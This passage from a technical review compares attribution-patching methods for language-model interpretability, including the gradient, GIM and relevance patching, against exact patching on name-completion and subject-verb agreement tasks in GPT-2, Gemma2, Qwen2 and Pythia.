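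These errors can change individual conclusions. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on name completion, at 0.77, but the estimate from a single gradient was 0.17, which ranked it 27th. The second-order estimate was 0.40, which ranked it 12th.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They expect LayerNorm to be nearly linear in normal operation, but they did not freeze or remove it to check. Their expectation is consistent with the GPT-2 removal experiment.

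On their measure, GIM was less accurate than one ordinary gradient in 12 of 13 comparisons, even though it did well on the circuit benchmark. GIM did better in a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M in the same paper. Correcting for compensation between components, as GIM does, may help when a researcher removes many components together, but it can overstate the effect of replacing only one.

### Relevance patching and sparse feature circuits

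Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Its rules for normalisation, activation functions and products of two branches match LibraGrad's, including the frozen divisor, but it applies no special rule to attention. RelP does no averaging and needs no more passes than attribution patching.

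They compared both methods with exact patching on 100 name-completion prompts in eight models. The table shows the correlation with the exact effects for four of these models:

| Model | Residual stream: gradient → RelP | Attention: gradient → RelP | MLP: gradient → RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
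| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. Multiplying every score by the same positive factor leaves a correlation unchanged, so the table gives little evidence about whether the scores are the right size.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on sparse feature circuits. The components of these circuits are features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split a model's activations into more interpretable parts. They looked for the features that Pythia-70M uses to match a verb to a singular or plural subject, selecting features on 300 examples and testing the circuits on 100 others. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, and somewhat more faithful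 when the circuits consisted of individual neurons. The experiment shows that RelP can replace the average with less computation, but it did not include a single ordinary gradient, so it does not show how much averaging had helped.

RelP's rule for activation functions may account for much of its gain in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, alone or in combination with the frozen divisor. Removing LayerNorm's nonlinearity did not make attribution patching more accurate there, whereas RelP, which also changes how derivatives pass through the activation functions, raised the correlation from 0.75 to 0.97. The comparison is indirect, because Baroni and colleagues retrained the model while RelP changes only the backward pass, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test RelP's rules separately.
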